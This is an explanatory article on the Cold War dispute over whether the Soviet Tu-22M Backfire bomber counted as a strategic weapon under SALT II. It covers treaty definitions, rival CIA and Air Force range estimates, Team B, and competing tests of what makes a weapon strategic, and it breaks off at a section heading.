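# The Backfire Bomber Dispute: When Does a Weapon Count as Strategic?

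## What was the Backfire, and what did SALT II count?

Backfire is the NATO name for the Tupolev Tu-22M, a twin-engined, swing-wing Soviet bomber that entered service in 1974. From that year until 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether it was a strategic weapon. The classification mattered because they were negotiating a treaty, SALT II, that put a single ceiling on each side's strategic weapons, and each bomber counted would take a place that could have gone to a missile. The Soviet air force and navy deployed the Backfire against land and sea targets around the edges of Eurasia, its peripheral mission. It also had some ability to reach the United States, though American agencies disagreed about how much.

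The dispute ended in June 1979, when the two sides left the Backfire out of the SALT II count. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, handed President Jimmy Carter a written statement about the aircraft's range, refuelling and rate of production. The US Senate never consented to the treaty, though both governments said they would keep to it.

### The aircraft

The Tupolev design bureau began work on the Backfire, designated Tu-22M, in the mid-1960s. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, the aircraft was entirely new, and its designation was a political ruse that suggested a variant of the Tu-22, an older medium bomber that NATO called Blinder. Its designers intended it for medium-range bombing and for attacking American aircraft carriers.

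An American reconnaissance satellite spotted the new bomber at an aircraft plant in Kazan in August 1969. The Space Review takes that date from the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), a secret report that the agency partly released in 2012. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study Croker wrote as an Air Force colonel at a State Department seminar in 1979–80, gives July 1970. The earlier date is probably better, because Croker drew his technical history largely from *Jane's* and the aviation press.

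American photo-interpreters came to distinguish three versions. The A model had large wing pods that caused considerable drag. The interpreters estimated that the Soviet Union built only seven, and satellites never found one at an operational base. The B model, which a satellite first photographed at Kazan in November 1971, had no pods and a wingspan nearly twelve feet longer. It reached the squadrons in the 1970s and was the version that mattered in the negotiations. The C model, with a different nose and air intakes, appeared at the Ramenskoye test centre near Moscow in August 1977 but did not reach even a training base until March 1981, almost two years after the treaty was signed.

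The Backfire's swing wings pivoted in flight, spreading for lift at low speed and fuel-efficient cruising, and folding back for supersonic flight. On the Backfire B, folding them reduced the span from 113 feet to 86. Croker lists a top speed of Mach 2.25 to 2.5 at high altitude and above Mach 1 at low altitude, with a cruising speed of Mach 0.82. These are estimates from open sources, but the general picture was not in dispute. Supersonic dashes and low flying help an aircraft get through heavily defended airspace, as a bomber must over NATO Europe or near a carrier group. With its wings spread, flying high and below the speed of sound, the same aircraft burns less fuel per mile and goes much farther. The design that made the Backfire good at the peripheral mission therefore also allowed long-range subsonic flight, which was the subject of much of the later argument.

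The Backfire could carry about 20,000 pounds of nuclear or conventional bombs, or large air-to-surface missiles that NATO called Kitchen and Kingfish. Early aircraft had a probe for refuelling in flight, but the Soviet Union had few tankers.

The B model reached two training bases in April and May 1974. Early in 1975, a squadron of Long Range Aviation, the Soviet air force's bomber arm, received eighteen in the south-west of the country. A Soviet naval aviation unit on the Black Sea began flying the aircraft the same year, and the two services eventually received roughly equal numbers. Croker rates it the best Soviet low-level strike aircraft because no other could fly low at high subsonic speed from the western Soviet Union to any point in NATO Europe and return. Production peaked at about thirty a year and stopped in 1993, by which time the plant had built just under 500.

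### What the talks limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. They aimed to cap the nuclear forces with which the United States and the Soviet Union could strike each other, using numerical limits that each side could check. The first round, SALT I, ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles.

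Neither document limited bombers. When the two sides first discussed talks in 1968, both were content to leave bombers out, for different reasons. According to Croker, the Soviet Union wanted to keep its air defences off the table, and any limit on bombers would have brought them up. The United States saw that it would be difficult to separate strategic aircraft from tactical ones, and its Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a bomber limit irrelevant when both countries were already cutting their strategic bomber forces. The subject came up anyway once the delegations met. The Americans spent much of one session looking for an acceptable definition of a heavy bomber but did not find one, and the parties postponed the matter to the next round. Negotiators were therefore already having trouble defining the category five years before they had reason to argue about a particular Soviet aircraft that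 might fall into it.

SALT II began in November 1972. The Interim Agreement had left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States. The Americans had accepted this because they were ahead in heavy bombers and in missiles with several warheads, and because they had nuclear-capable aircraft stationed within reach of Soviet territory. Now they wanted equal numbers, and President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to them at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to a history of the talks published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, each side was allowed a combined total, called the aggregate, of 2,400 launchers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launchers of submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. By early 1975 the delegations in Geneva disagreed fundamentally on two points, one of which was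 whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber.

The aggregate was a count of delivery vehicles. A missile launcher counted as one however many warheads its missile carried, and a heavy bomber normally counted as one whatever its bomb load. Each side could choose its own mixture within the total, so a country could have more bombers by giving up missiles. Lower ceilings inside the aggregate dealt with multiple warheads and long-range cruise missiles. The negotiators later added air-to-surface ballistic missiles to the list, although neither side had any. Weapons in reserve or in mothballs counted along with those on duty. The ceiling was to be 2,400 when the treaty entered into force and then fall to 2,250, with the last reductions complete by 31 December 1981.

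When the two leaders signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, their chief negotiators signed a statement of the strategic offensive arms each side had on 1 November 1978. It appears with the treaty in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The totals below are sums of the statement's figures.

| Declared on 1 November 1978 | Soviet Union | United States |
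|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,398 | 1,054 |
| SLBM launchers | 950 | 656 |
| Heavy bombers | 156 | 574 |
| Total | 2,504 | 2,284 |

The Soviet Union was thus 104 over the first ceiling and 254 over the second. The United States was under the first but would have had to give up 34 weapons to meet the second. The 156 Soviet heavy bombers in the table do not include any Backfires. If Backfires had counted, Moscow would have had to remove one more missile launcher or older bomber for each Backfire it kept. The Space Review reports that there were 235 Backfires by 1984, about 50 percent more than the number of Soviet heavy bombers in the table.

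### A distance for missiles, a list for bombers

Article II of the treaty defines the weapons it covers, but it does not use the same method for all of them. It defines land-based missiles by range. An ICBM launcher is one for ballistic missiles that can fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, "that is, a range in excess of 5,500 kilometers". The owner's intentions for the missile do not matter. Two governments can still disagree about how far a given missile flies, but the threshold is fixed, and flight tests provide evidence that the other side can observe. To make counting easier, the parties also agreed that once they had developed and tested a launcher for an ICBM, all launchers of that type would count.

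Submarine missiles did not need a distance. With small exceptions for older types, a launcher counted because it was on a submarine.

Article II of SALT II defines heavy bombers in four subparagraphs. The first lists the aircraft that count "currently": the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet "Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types", which NATO called Bear and Bison. The second covers later aircraft whose ability to do a heavy bomber's job is "similar or superior" to that of the listed types. The other two cover any type of bomber with cruise missiles of more than 600 kilometres' range, or with air-to-surface ballistic missiles.

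This definition gives no range for a bomber. It lists the B-1, although the United States had cancelled it and had only four, but omits the Backfire, which had been in service for five years. The second subparagraph does not obviously cover the Backfire either, because it opens with the words "in the future" and the Backfire was already in service. Even for a new aircraft, the clause is nearly circular, because it defines a heavy bomber as one that can do what heavy bombers do. The parties knew the definition was incomplete. In the agreed statements that accompany the article, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), they left the criteria for "similar or superior" to be settled later in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they had set up in 1972 to handle compliance questions.

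Neither government can have been applying the treaty's cruise missile clause to the Backfire, because the data that both sides signed show no Soviet bombers in that category. Yet Croker puts the range of the Backfire's missiles at about 500 miles (800 kilometres) from high altitude. If that was right, and if the missiles met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, the aircraft should have counted on those grounds alone.

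SALT II used a list partly because attempts at a real definition had gone badly. Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon in the talks until 1974, told Croker that his office had once produced a definition with separate provisions for jets, turboprops and swing-wing aircraft. It was very complicated, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's simpler approach of naming types won. In early 1975 a working group under General Edward Rowny, the Joint Chiefs' representative, tried again to write a definition. By May its debates had become so bitter that the head of the American delegation, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his people to stop trying.

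Verification is the other part of the answer, or at least a strong argument for the result. Each side was to check the other using photographic satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls national technical means, with no inspectors on the ground. Article XV barred both sides from interfering with these sensors or deliberately concealing things from them. An analyst can use a satellite photograph to tell a Bear from a B-52 and to count the Bears on an airfield, but cannot see from it how far an aircraft will fly. A list of names therefore suited the sensors, and so did the treaty's rule for exceptions, which excluded an aircraft of a listed type from the count only if visible features showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job.

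A list, however, does not settle the argument when a government wants to know why a particular aircraft is not on it. People then turn to how far the aircraft can fly, which is awkward to define. *Range* is how far an aircraft can fly in one direction before its fuel runs out. *Radius* is how far it can fly to a target and still return, which is at most half the range. A ballistic missile has no radius because it does not return. The negotiators defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. They did not define range for bombers, whose range varies with altitude, speed and load, and increases with each aerial refuelling.

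The table shows what would have happened if SALT II had applied the 5,500 kilometres from its missile paragraph to bombers. Croker gives unrefuelled high-altitude ranges for the main aircraft of the time, which the table converts to kilometres and halves for a rough radius.

| Aircraft | Range (nautical miles) | Range (km) | Half the range (km) | Named in Article II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52G/H (US) | 10,000 | 18,500 | 9,300 | Yes |
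| Bison (USSR) | 7,000 | 13,000 | 6,500 | Yes |
| Bear (USSR) | 6,775 | 12,500 | 6,300 | Yes |
| B-1 (US) | 6,100 | 11,300 | 5,600 | Yes |
| B-52D (US) | 6,025 | 11,200 | 5,600 | Yes |
| Backfire (USSR) | 5,000+ | 9,300+ | 4,600+ | No |
| Badger (USSR) | 4,250 | 7,900 | 3,900 | No |
| FB-111 (US) | 3,100 | 5,700 | 2,900 | No |

If 5,500 kilometres is a range, every aircraft here would have counted, including the Backfire, the Badger (an older Soviet medium bomber) and the American FB-111. If it is a radius, the aircraft that qualify are the ones on the treaty's list, which leaves out the Backfire. This match is tentative, because the B-1 and the B-52D exceed 5,500 kilometres by less than 150 when radius is taken as half the range, and a real radius is somewhat shorter because aircraft keep fuel in reserve.

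American estimates of the Backfire's range in 1976 ran from 3,525 to 5,400 nautical miles, or about 6,500 to 10,000 kilometres. All of these exceed 5,500 kilometres if the rule refers to one-way range, but fall short if it refers to radius, the distance a bomber can fly out and still return. Better intelligence about the aircraft's range would therefore not have settled the matter under this rule. The two sides would first have had to decide whether a bomber that can reach its target but not return performs the mission of a heavy bomber.

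SALT also had no other category for the Backfire. The Soviet government called it a "medium-range bomber" in its 1979 statement, but SALT did not define a medium bomber. According to Croker, the Pentagon defined one as an aircraft designed for an unrefuelled operating radius of under 1,000 nautical miles. Half of even the lowest estimate of the Backfire's range is more than 1,700 nautical miles.

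## How far could the Backfire fly, and why did American agencies disagree?

American analysts had no Backfire to test, so they estimated its range from data collected by satellites and listening posts. By 1976, the Air Force put its unrefuelled range at 5,400 nautical miles, while the CIA and the State Department put it at 3,525 to 4,150. The Space Review reports that the actual range, which became known after the Cold War, was about 3,700 nautical miles, near the bottom of the CIA's range of estimates. The Air Force's estimate was 46 percent too high. This comparison is a little rough because the 3,700 figure doesn't specify a bomb load or a version of the aircraft, but no plausible correction would close a gap of 1,700 nautical miles.

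### From photographs to a range

Analysts started by measuring the aircraft. By the mid-1970s the best American reconnaissance satellites, the GAMBIT series, could photograph details smaller than 30 centimetres. Interpreters could measure the width of the Backfire's fuselage and check the scale against an aircraft of known size on the same airfield, such as the Bear. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Three-Dimensional Model Announcement* describes a fifteen-pound model of the Backfire B that the centre made for its own analysts.

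Measurements like these give the volume inside the fuselage and wings. The analysts then had to estimate how much of that volume held fuel, which they could not see from above. Engines, air ducts, landing gear, electronics, crew and weapons take up room, and some of the remaining space cannot be used for fuel because the aircraft has to stay balanced.

Two British journalists followed the same steps without classified information. In early 1977 the American magazine *Aviation Week* printed a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, of the rival *Flight International*, enlarged it, traced it with an artist's device for turning pictures into scale drawings, and estimated the volume from the drawing. They concluded that the aircraft carried 50 tonnes of fuel. Sweetman later told The Space Review that their figure was low because the outer wings were too thin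 to hold much fuel and the fuselage tanks could not extend forward to the cockpit. If they had, nearly all the fuel would have been ahead of the centre of gravity, and the aircraft would have gone out of balance as the fuel burned. A Tupolev bureau fact sheet that Sweetman saw in 1992 gave the figure as 54 tonnes.

The reference books of the 1970s gave much higher figures. The data that Croker compiled from *Jane's* and similar publications include a fuel load of 150,110 pounds, or 68 tonnes.

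Besides the fuel load, analysts had to estimate the engines' fuel consumption and the aircraft's drag. Croker describes the engines as modified versions of those on the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner that Western observers had seen at the 1973 Paris Air Show. Analysts could therefore reason from a related engine, but they could not determine fuel consumption from photographs. They had to estimate drag from the aircraft's shape. Finally, they had to choose a flight profile, the heights and speeds at which the bomber would fly each part of its mission.

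The standard way to combine these quantities for a jet in steady cruising flight is the Breguet range equation:

R = (V ÷ c) × (L ÷ D) × ln(W₀ ÷ W₁)

R is the range and V is the cruising speed. The term c is the specific fuel consumption, the pounds of fuel the engines burn per hour for each pound of thrust. L ÷ D is the ratio of lift to drag, or how many pounds of aircraft the wings hold up for each pound of air resistance. W₀ is the aircraft's weight at the start of the cruise, and W₁ is its weight at the end. The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the last tonne of fuel carries it farther than the first.

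This illustration combines figures from different sources. Suppose a Backfire takes off at 270,000 pounds, the maximum in Croker's data, burns the 150,110 pounds of fuel listed in the same table, and flies the Air Force's 5,400 nautical miles. Its final weight is 119,890 pounds, and the logarithm of 270,000 ÷ 119,890 is 0.812. If it instead carries the 54 tonnes of fuel in Tupolev's fact sheet, about 119,050 pounds, with the same take-off weight, speed, engines and drag, its final weight is 150,950 pounds and the logarithm falls to 0.581. The range falls in proportion, to about 3,870 nautical miles, so changing the fuel load alone brings the Air Force's estimate within the CIA's band.

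"All else equal" here means holding the take-off weight constant, so 31,000 pounds of additional structure or cargo replace the missing fuel. If the aircraft was instead as light without fuel as the reference books listed, it also took off lighter, and the same calculation gives about 4,590 nautical miles. An analyst who knew the right fuel load could still get the range wrong by 700 miles by using the wrong empty weight. The illustration also assumes that the Air Force's range was based on a fuel load like the one in *Jane's*, which is a guess.

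In the reference-book figures, the empty weight of 114,790 pounds and the full fuel load add up to 264,900 pounds, which leaves only 5,100 pounds for the crew and any weapons. To carry the maximum payload of 22,075 pounds, the aircraft would have had to leave some 17,000 pounds of fuel behind, so it could not have flown the listed maximum range with the listed maximum bomb load.

### What the estimates meant on a map

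The American figures assumed the most economical flight, high and subsonic with the wings spread. The Soviet figure looks much lower. Tupolev claimed a combat radius of only 2,200 kilometres for early aircraft, according to *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough*, a post on MiGFlug's commercial aviation blog, which is not a strong authority. Doubling that radius gives a range of 4,400 kilometres, or about 2,400 nautical miles, which is less than even the CIA's lowest estimate.

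The Soviet claim and the CIA's estimate could still both have been true. A radius for attacking a defended target would normally include a supersonic dash or a stretch at low level, and both use a lot of fuel. At twice the speed of sound, V in the Breguet equation is higher, but the lift-to-drag ratio, L ÷ D, drops sharply. With the afterburners on, c also rises, because the engines may burn more than twice as much fuel for each pound of thrust. The net effect is fewer miles per tonne of fuel. An aircraft with a range of 3,700 nautical miles has a simple radius of about 3,400 kilometres on an economical flight, and some time at supersonic speed could reduce that to the 2,200 kilometres the Soviets claimed. That figure would not, however, apply to the mission that concerned the Americans, since a crew bound for the United States would have saved its fuel on the long crossing.

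The table puts the main figures on one footing. The one-way ranges for sources that gave a radius are simply double the radius.

| Estimate | As given | One-way range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Early Western analysis, in Croker | Range of 4,775–5,200 nautical miles | 4,775–5,200 |
| Reference books, in Croker | Radius of 2,500+ nautical miles | 5,000+ |
| Air Force, 1976 | Range of 5,400 nautical miles | 5,400 |
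| CIA and State Department, 1976 | Range of 3,525–4,150 nautical miles | 3,525–4,150 |
| Soviet claim, in MiGFlug | Radius of 2,200 kilometres | 2,400, probably on a costlier profile |
| Figure known after the Cold War | Range of 3,700 nautical miles | 3,700 |

Whether these ranges threatened the United States depended on where the flight began and ended. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) considered unrefuelled subsonic flights from forward staging bases, with the crews landing afterwards in third countries. Staging means that a bomber stationed deep in the Soviet Union first flies to an airfield nearer the target and refuels on the ground. Croker mentions reports of Backfires flying reconnaissance from the Kola peninsula, around Murmansk, and from Anadyr on the Bering Sea. Both are good starting points for flights to North America.

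The distances below are great-circle distances, the shortest over the globe. They do not account for wind, fuel reserves or detours around defences. Cuba is used as an example of a third country.

| Flight | Nautical miles | Within the CIA's 3,525–4,150? | Within the Air Force's 5,400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anadyr to Seattle | 2,150 | Yes | Yes |
| Anadyr to Seattle and back | 4,300 | No | Yes |
| Murmansk to New York | 3,480 | Barely | Yes |
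| Murmansk to New York, then Havana | 4,620 | No | Yes |
| Murmansk to New York and back | 6,970 | No | No |

By both estimates, therefore, a Backfire could bomb some American cities. By the CIA's estimate, the crew would then have run out of fuel, or at best have had to find somewhere to land in North America. By the Air Force's, the aircraft could have returned home after bombing the Pacific north-west, or flown on to Cuba after bombing the east coast. The agencies were arguing about whether an attack on the United States was an ordinary mission for this aircraft or a desperate one.

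Refuelling in the air affects range more than any of these factors. An aircraft that flies 3,700 nautical miles on 54 tonnes of fuel, again from a take-off weight of 270,000 pounds, covers about 1,600 miles on the first half of its fuel. If a tanker then fills it up, it can fly another 3,700, or 5,300 in all. Even on the CIA's estimate, a single transfer of 27 tonnes would have given the Backfire nearly the range that the Air Force credited it with. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in a later profile, describes targets at intercontinental range as within the aircraft's reach "given the right equipment".

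The tanker has to reach the meeting point with 27 tonnes of fuel to spare and then get home. The Air Force took the refuelling probes on the early Backfires as a sign that the bomber was designed to fly long distances, while the CIA pointed to the shortage of Soviet tankers. Neither argument was discussed much in Geneva at first, because the intelligence that the American delegation received in 1975 covered only unrefuelled performance. Croker explains that Washington did not want to discuss refuelling because American bombers depended heavily on it and the United States wanted to keep its own tanker fleet out of the talks.

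### The CIA changes its mind

Analysts had been arguing about the Backfire's range since 1971, but most estimates from the first few years gave it a long range. These included estimates by two American aircraft makers, North American Rockwell and General Dynamics, and by the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. The CIA then re-examined the question. According to its own later chronology, other agencies knew of the new analysis by April 1975. An organisation whose name is still secret did one study for it, and the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas did another, though the company may have used inputs that another office supplied.

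The new estimate was much lower, but it is unclear by how much. The Space Review gives the CIA's new figure as "2,222 kilometers (1,200 nautical miles), less than the previous estimate". The 1,200 nautical miles is much more likely to be the size of the reduction than the new range, although the quotation, read literally, gives it as the range. A bomber with a range of only 1,200 nautical miles could not have flown from Anadyr to Seattle even one way, yet the CIA granted the Backfire some capability against the United States that same year. Subtracting 1,200 from the early estimate of 4,775 to 5,200 leaves 3,575 to 4,000, which is within the CIA's band. However, 1,200 nautical miles is also almost exactly the radius that Tupolev claimed, so someone may have mixed up the two figures.

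Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, reasonably asked why everyone else's estimates were higher than the CIA's. He was a hard-liner on the Soviet Union who, in the words of the journalist William Burrows, "despises the CIA". In August 1976 the CIA office responsible for the new study replied persuasively that the earlier estimates all rested on the same unvalidated assumptions: that most of the available volume held fuel, that the engines performed like an uprated version of the supersonic airliner's, and that the aircraft had the best possible aerodynamics for take-off and cruise. If the CIA was right, the four organisations' results did not confirm one another, because they all depended on the same assumptions.

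The CIA added that it had new information. The declassified reply does not identify it, but the security markings show that the reply drew on satellite imagery and intercepted communications. The CIA also discussed the design of the landing gear, which a satellite cannot see from above, so it probably had photographs of the aircraft taking off or landing. By one account it even had telemetry, the measurements that a test aircraft radios to the ground. Telemetry would have been far better evidence than volume estimates, but the claim is hard to check.

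Keegan and his staff also argued that the Backfire B flew farther than its predecessor because it had a larger wing and had lost the drag-producing pods. The CIA cited an unpublished study by NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, in which the larger wing's extra drag cancelled the benefit. Croker, writing later from public sources, agreed with Keegan that the B model performed better. Keegan's staff raised the angle at which the aircraft lifted its nose on the runway, and whether it gained from ground effect, the extra lift that a wing gets close to the surface. These details affect how heavy an aircraft can be and still take off, but the CIA's analysts thought they made little difference to the maximum range. Keegan also argued that the Soviet Union must be building more Backfires because the factory had grown. The CIA replied that the 20 percent increase in floor space might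 just as well be for maintaining finished aircraft.

In mid-August Keegan complained again and proposed two aerospace executives for an independent review of the CIA's work, and the CIA accepted. In an internal memorandum on 17 August, a naval intelligence officer doubted that more analysis would end the quarrel. He wrote that the evidence was inconclusive, the methods were very complex, and the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

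### Accusations in the press

By then the quarrel had leaked. The CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976), a newspaper or magazine column from that August kept in the agency's files, criticized the CIA under George H. W. Bush, its director and a former Republican party chairman. It charged that the agency had "suddenly" cut its estimate of the Backfire's range to about half of what people had previously thought, using partial data. The column called the result politically convenient for an administration that wanted to concede the point to Moscow. Bush sent the column to the White House with a handwritten note saying it made him want to climb a wall.

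"About half" was wrong if the CIA's figures that summer resembled its December figures, since half of 5,400 is 2,700 and the lowest December figure was 3,525. The insinuation was more serious, and *Aviation Week* repeated it in September. Bush wrote to the editor that he had never received a suggestion to slant intelligence and would never entertain one, and that his analysts would resign first. The file that contains Bush's *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr.* (1976) shows that he sent the magazine's story and his reply to the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, and that he called on Representative Jack Kemp, whom critics had convinced that the CIA study was inaccurate. It also shows that he told President Ford he was considering asking a congressional committee to investigate the charges, because he was confident that it would clear the CIA.

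Bush was not a neutral witness, but the dates support his account. If other agencies already knew of the lower estimate in April 1975, the work was under way while William Colby was still director, before Bush took over. The estimate also weakened the official American position. In March 1977, advisers were still reminding the CIA's director before a television interview that the United States regarded the Backfire as comparable to the Bison and wanted it counted. Some in the administration may well have been looking for a way to abandon that position, which would explain why they welcomed the estimate, but the analysts changed it for technical reasons, which they had set out in writing.

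### The split estimate of December 1976

National Intelligence Estimates are the joint judgments of all the American intelligence agencies. NIE 11-3/8-76, the estimate on Soviet strategic forces, is dated 21 December 1976 in the official list *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*. The State Department later printed the text in volume XXXV of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*. The passages on the Backfire show how far the agencies agreed and where they disagreed.

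All the agencies accepted that the aircraft was well suited to the peripheral mission, and that it had some capability against the United States if it flew high and below the speed of sound. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, and Air Force intelligence called the unrefuelled capability "significant", while the CIA and the State Department called it "marginal". All agreed that refuelling would increase that capability considerably, even on the lowest estimate of performance, and that the Soviet Union could modify the aircraft to fly farther. According to Croker, the Defense Department thought the Soviet Union could do this fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in the weapons bay. Better engines or a longer fuselage would take more work.

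The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do with the aircraft. The majority thought Moscow was unlikely to assign Backfires to intercontinental missions. They reasoned that if it did so in substantial numbers, it would almost certainly improve the aircraft or build suitable tankers first, and either step would give some warning. The DIA, the Army, the Air Force and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, dissented. They conceded that the evidence showed only peripheral and naval attack as the current primary missions. But they argued that the Soviet Union could use the longer reach whenever it liked, so the bomber was a threat to the United States as it stood. Air Force intelligence alone predicted that part of the force would have American targets.

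A better range estimate could in principle settle the first disagreement, but it would do little to settle the second, because even the lowest estimate allowed a one-way attack. Keegan tended to conflate the two. He sometimes argued that because the Backfire could attack the United States in certain circumstances, it would, although there was no sign of Soviet preparations such as a growing tanker fleet.

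### Team B

While the agencies were drafting, a group of outside experts, which became known as Team B, was reviewing the same secret material. Ford had set up the exercise in May 1976, with Bush's agreement, after critics accused the CIA of consistently underestimating Soviet weapons production. Team B's report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), has a separate section on the Backfire. In an extract published in *From the Archive (2025)*, a feature in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, Team B claimed to have found flaws in the national estimates that persisted even when the teams drafting them changed.

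Team B made no estimate of the Backfire's range, but compared the CIA's numbers with the Air Force's. It did predict that there would be 500 of the aircraft by 1984; the actual number was 235. At its peak rate of about thirty a year, the Kazan plant would have needed almost seventeen years to build 500.

That was a bad forecast, but it had a different cause from the Air Force's range error, since a wrong fuel load would not lead anyone to overestimate a factory's output. People who retell the story tend to treat the two as one mistake, perhaps because both were overestimates. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, uses the Team B affair as one of his cases of politicisation, which he defines as manipulating estimates to reflect policy preferences. He concludes that the Nixon and Ford administrations both ended up politicising intelligence on the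 Soviet strategic threat. He blames leaders who needed public support for controversial policies, and finds organisational or individual explanations less satisfying.

### Why was the Air Force so far off?

Robert Clark, whose textbook on intelligence analysis uses the Backfire as an example, blames worst-case estimating and premature closure. Analysts had long expected a new Soviet intercontinental bomber, and when a new bomber appeared they picked out the evidence that fitted. Modest overestimates could have produced a large error, because the Breguet range equation multiplies three factors, which are speed divided by fuel consumption, lift divided by drag, and a fuel term. Overestimating each by just over 13 percent would turn 3,700 nautical miles into 5,400. The assumptions that the CIA found behind the older estimates all favored a longer range, and the Tupolev fact sheet later bore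 out the agency's doubts about the most important one, the volume available for fuel. This explanation is the best supported, because it rests on a 1976 document and a 1992 check.

Clark also suggests that analysts were mirror-imaging, or assuming that the Soviets built aircraft the way Americans did. He writes that an American bomber of the Backfire's size and shape could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used more fuel. This is plausible and would explain the high range estimates from two American manufacturers, but it is Clark's inference, and nobody has produced a paper in which an analyst reasons that way.

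The Space Review puts more weight on the interests of the service. President Eisenhower had wanted civilians to interpret satellite intelligence because he expected the armed forces to exaggerate Soviet strength to get larger budgets. An air force gains from an enemy with long-range bombers, since it can then ask for interceptors and new bombers. The pattern lasted. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, described a congressman who asked the CIA for a briefing when he wanted to contest the Pentagon's case for new chemical weapons. But service interest doesn't fully explain the high estimate of the Backfire's range. The Royal Air Force had nothing to gain from the American budget, and its range estimate was also high. The Army, which flew no bombers, joined the dissent of December 1976. Service interest more convincingly explains why Keegan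 would not give up the estimate after the CIA had shown what was wrong with it than why the estimate was high in the first place.

The most dramatic evidence about Keegan comes from Sweetman. He recalls that soon after *Flight International* published its figures, a puzzled engineer from McDonnell Douglas rang to ask how two journalists had got the same numbers as his team, which was working for the CIA. The engineer said Keegan had threatened to interfere with the company's contract for the F-15 fighter unless the team changed its results, and that the head of the company, Sanford McDonnell, had refused. If Keegan did make this threat, it was a gross abuse. But Sweetman published the story in 2015, almost forty years later, and it rests entirely on his memory of what one unnamed engineer told him. In Clark's version, the CIA and the Air Force each hired a team at McDonnell Douglas and each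 accused the other of slanting the evidence. *The Space Review* found no evidence of an Air Force team.

Even by Sweetman's account, the pressure failed, so it cannot explain the high estimate. His calculation is more useful than his anecdote, because two men with a magazine photograph and a pocket calculator came within eight percent of the real fuel load, and anyone can repeat their steps.

According to the blog MiGFlug, the Pentagon's DIA later lowered its estimate from about 5,000 kilometres to about 4,000. These figures look like radii, because twice 5,000 kilometres is 5,400 nautical miles, the Air Force's estimate of the range. Twice 4,000 kilometres is about 4,300 nautical miles, just above the top of the CIA's 1976 estimate. The blog doesn't date the change, and the year sometimes given, 1985, is unconfirmed. The 1985 edition of the Pentagon's public survey of Soviet forces, which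 the Federation of American Scientists has put online, still listed the Backfire among "manned strategic bombers".

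## Should a weapon be classed by what it can do or by what it is for?

Even a perfect estimate of the Backfire's range would not have told the negotiators whether to count it, because they had not agreed on what makes a weapon strategic. The arguments of the 1970s drew on four different tests:

- Capability: a weapon is strategic if it can reach the other side's homeland at all.
- Design: it is strategic if its builders optimised it for attacking that homeland.
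- Deployment: it is strategic if its bases, units and training prepare it for such an attack.
- Geography: it is strategic if it can strike the other homeland from where it stands, however short its range.

### Four tests, one aircraft

The Backfire was strategic if classed by what it could do. Even on the CIA's low estimate of its range, it could reach some American cities on a one-way mission. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 25 July 1975 record CIA director William Colby telling President Ford that the aircraft could cover the entire United States on one-way missions from its existing bases, without tankers. Colby was probably still using the older, higher estimate, because the lower one would not have covered the whole country.

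The Backfire was not designed as a strategic weapon. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted some limit on it, but he agreed that the Soviet Union had designed it for peripheral missions. He said that all the American studies pointed that way, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for 17 September 1975. Critics had some evidence to the contrary. The Air Force had cited the refuelling probe, and the Heritage Foundation took the B model's enlarged wing as a sign that the designers cared most about range. Croker adds that the navigation equipment suited long flights over water, though a crew hunting an aircraft carrier would also need to navigate over water.

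Deployment also suggested a peripheral mission, but the evidence was weaker than it seemed. About half the aircraft went to naval aviation, and the early bases were ones that the medium-range Blinder had used. The other half went to Long Range Aviation, which also flew the Bears and Bisons that everyone counted as strategic. The navy flew Bears too, for reconnaissance, so an aircraft's service did not settle its mission. Its base did not settle it either, because Murmansk is a good place from which to attack both North Atlantic convoys and New York.

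Whether the Backfire counted as strategic by geography depended on its range, which was disputed. The Soviet navy's first Backfires were based on the Black Sea. The shortest route from Crimea to New York is about 4,370 nautical miles, well within the Air Force's range estimate of 5,400 but beyond the CIA's highest estimate of 4,150. If the CIA was right, a crew in Crimea would have had to refuel at an airfield farther north before it could threaten New York.

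Apart from the range, American officials disputed little of this. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a 1980 report that intelligence had assessed the Backfire's main functions as peripheral and naval attack. In the same passage, he wrote that it could strike between continents. The officials who wanted to count it and those who did not mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about which ones should decide the matter.

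### The case for capability

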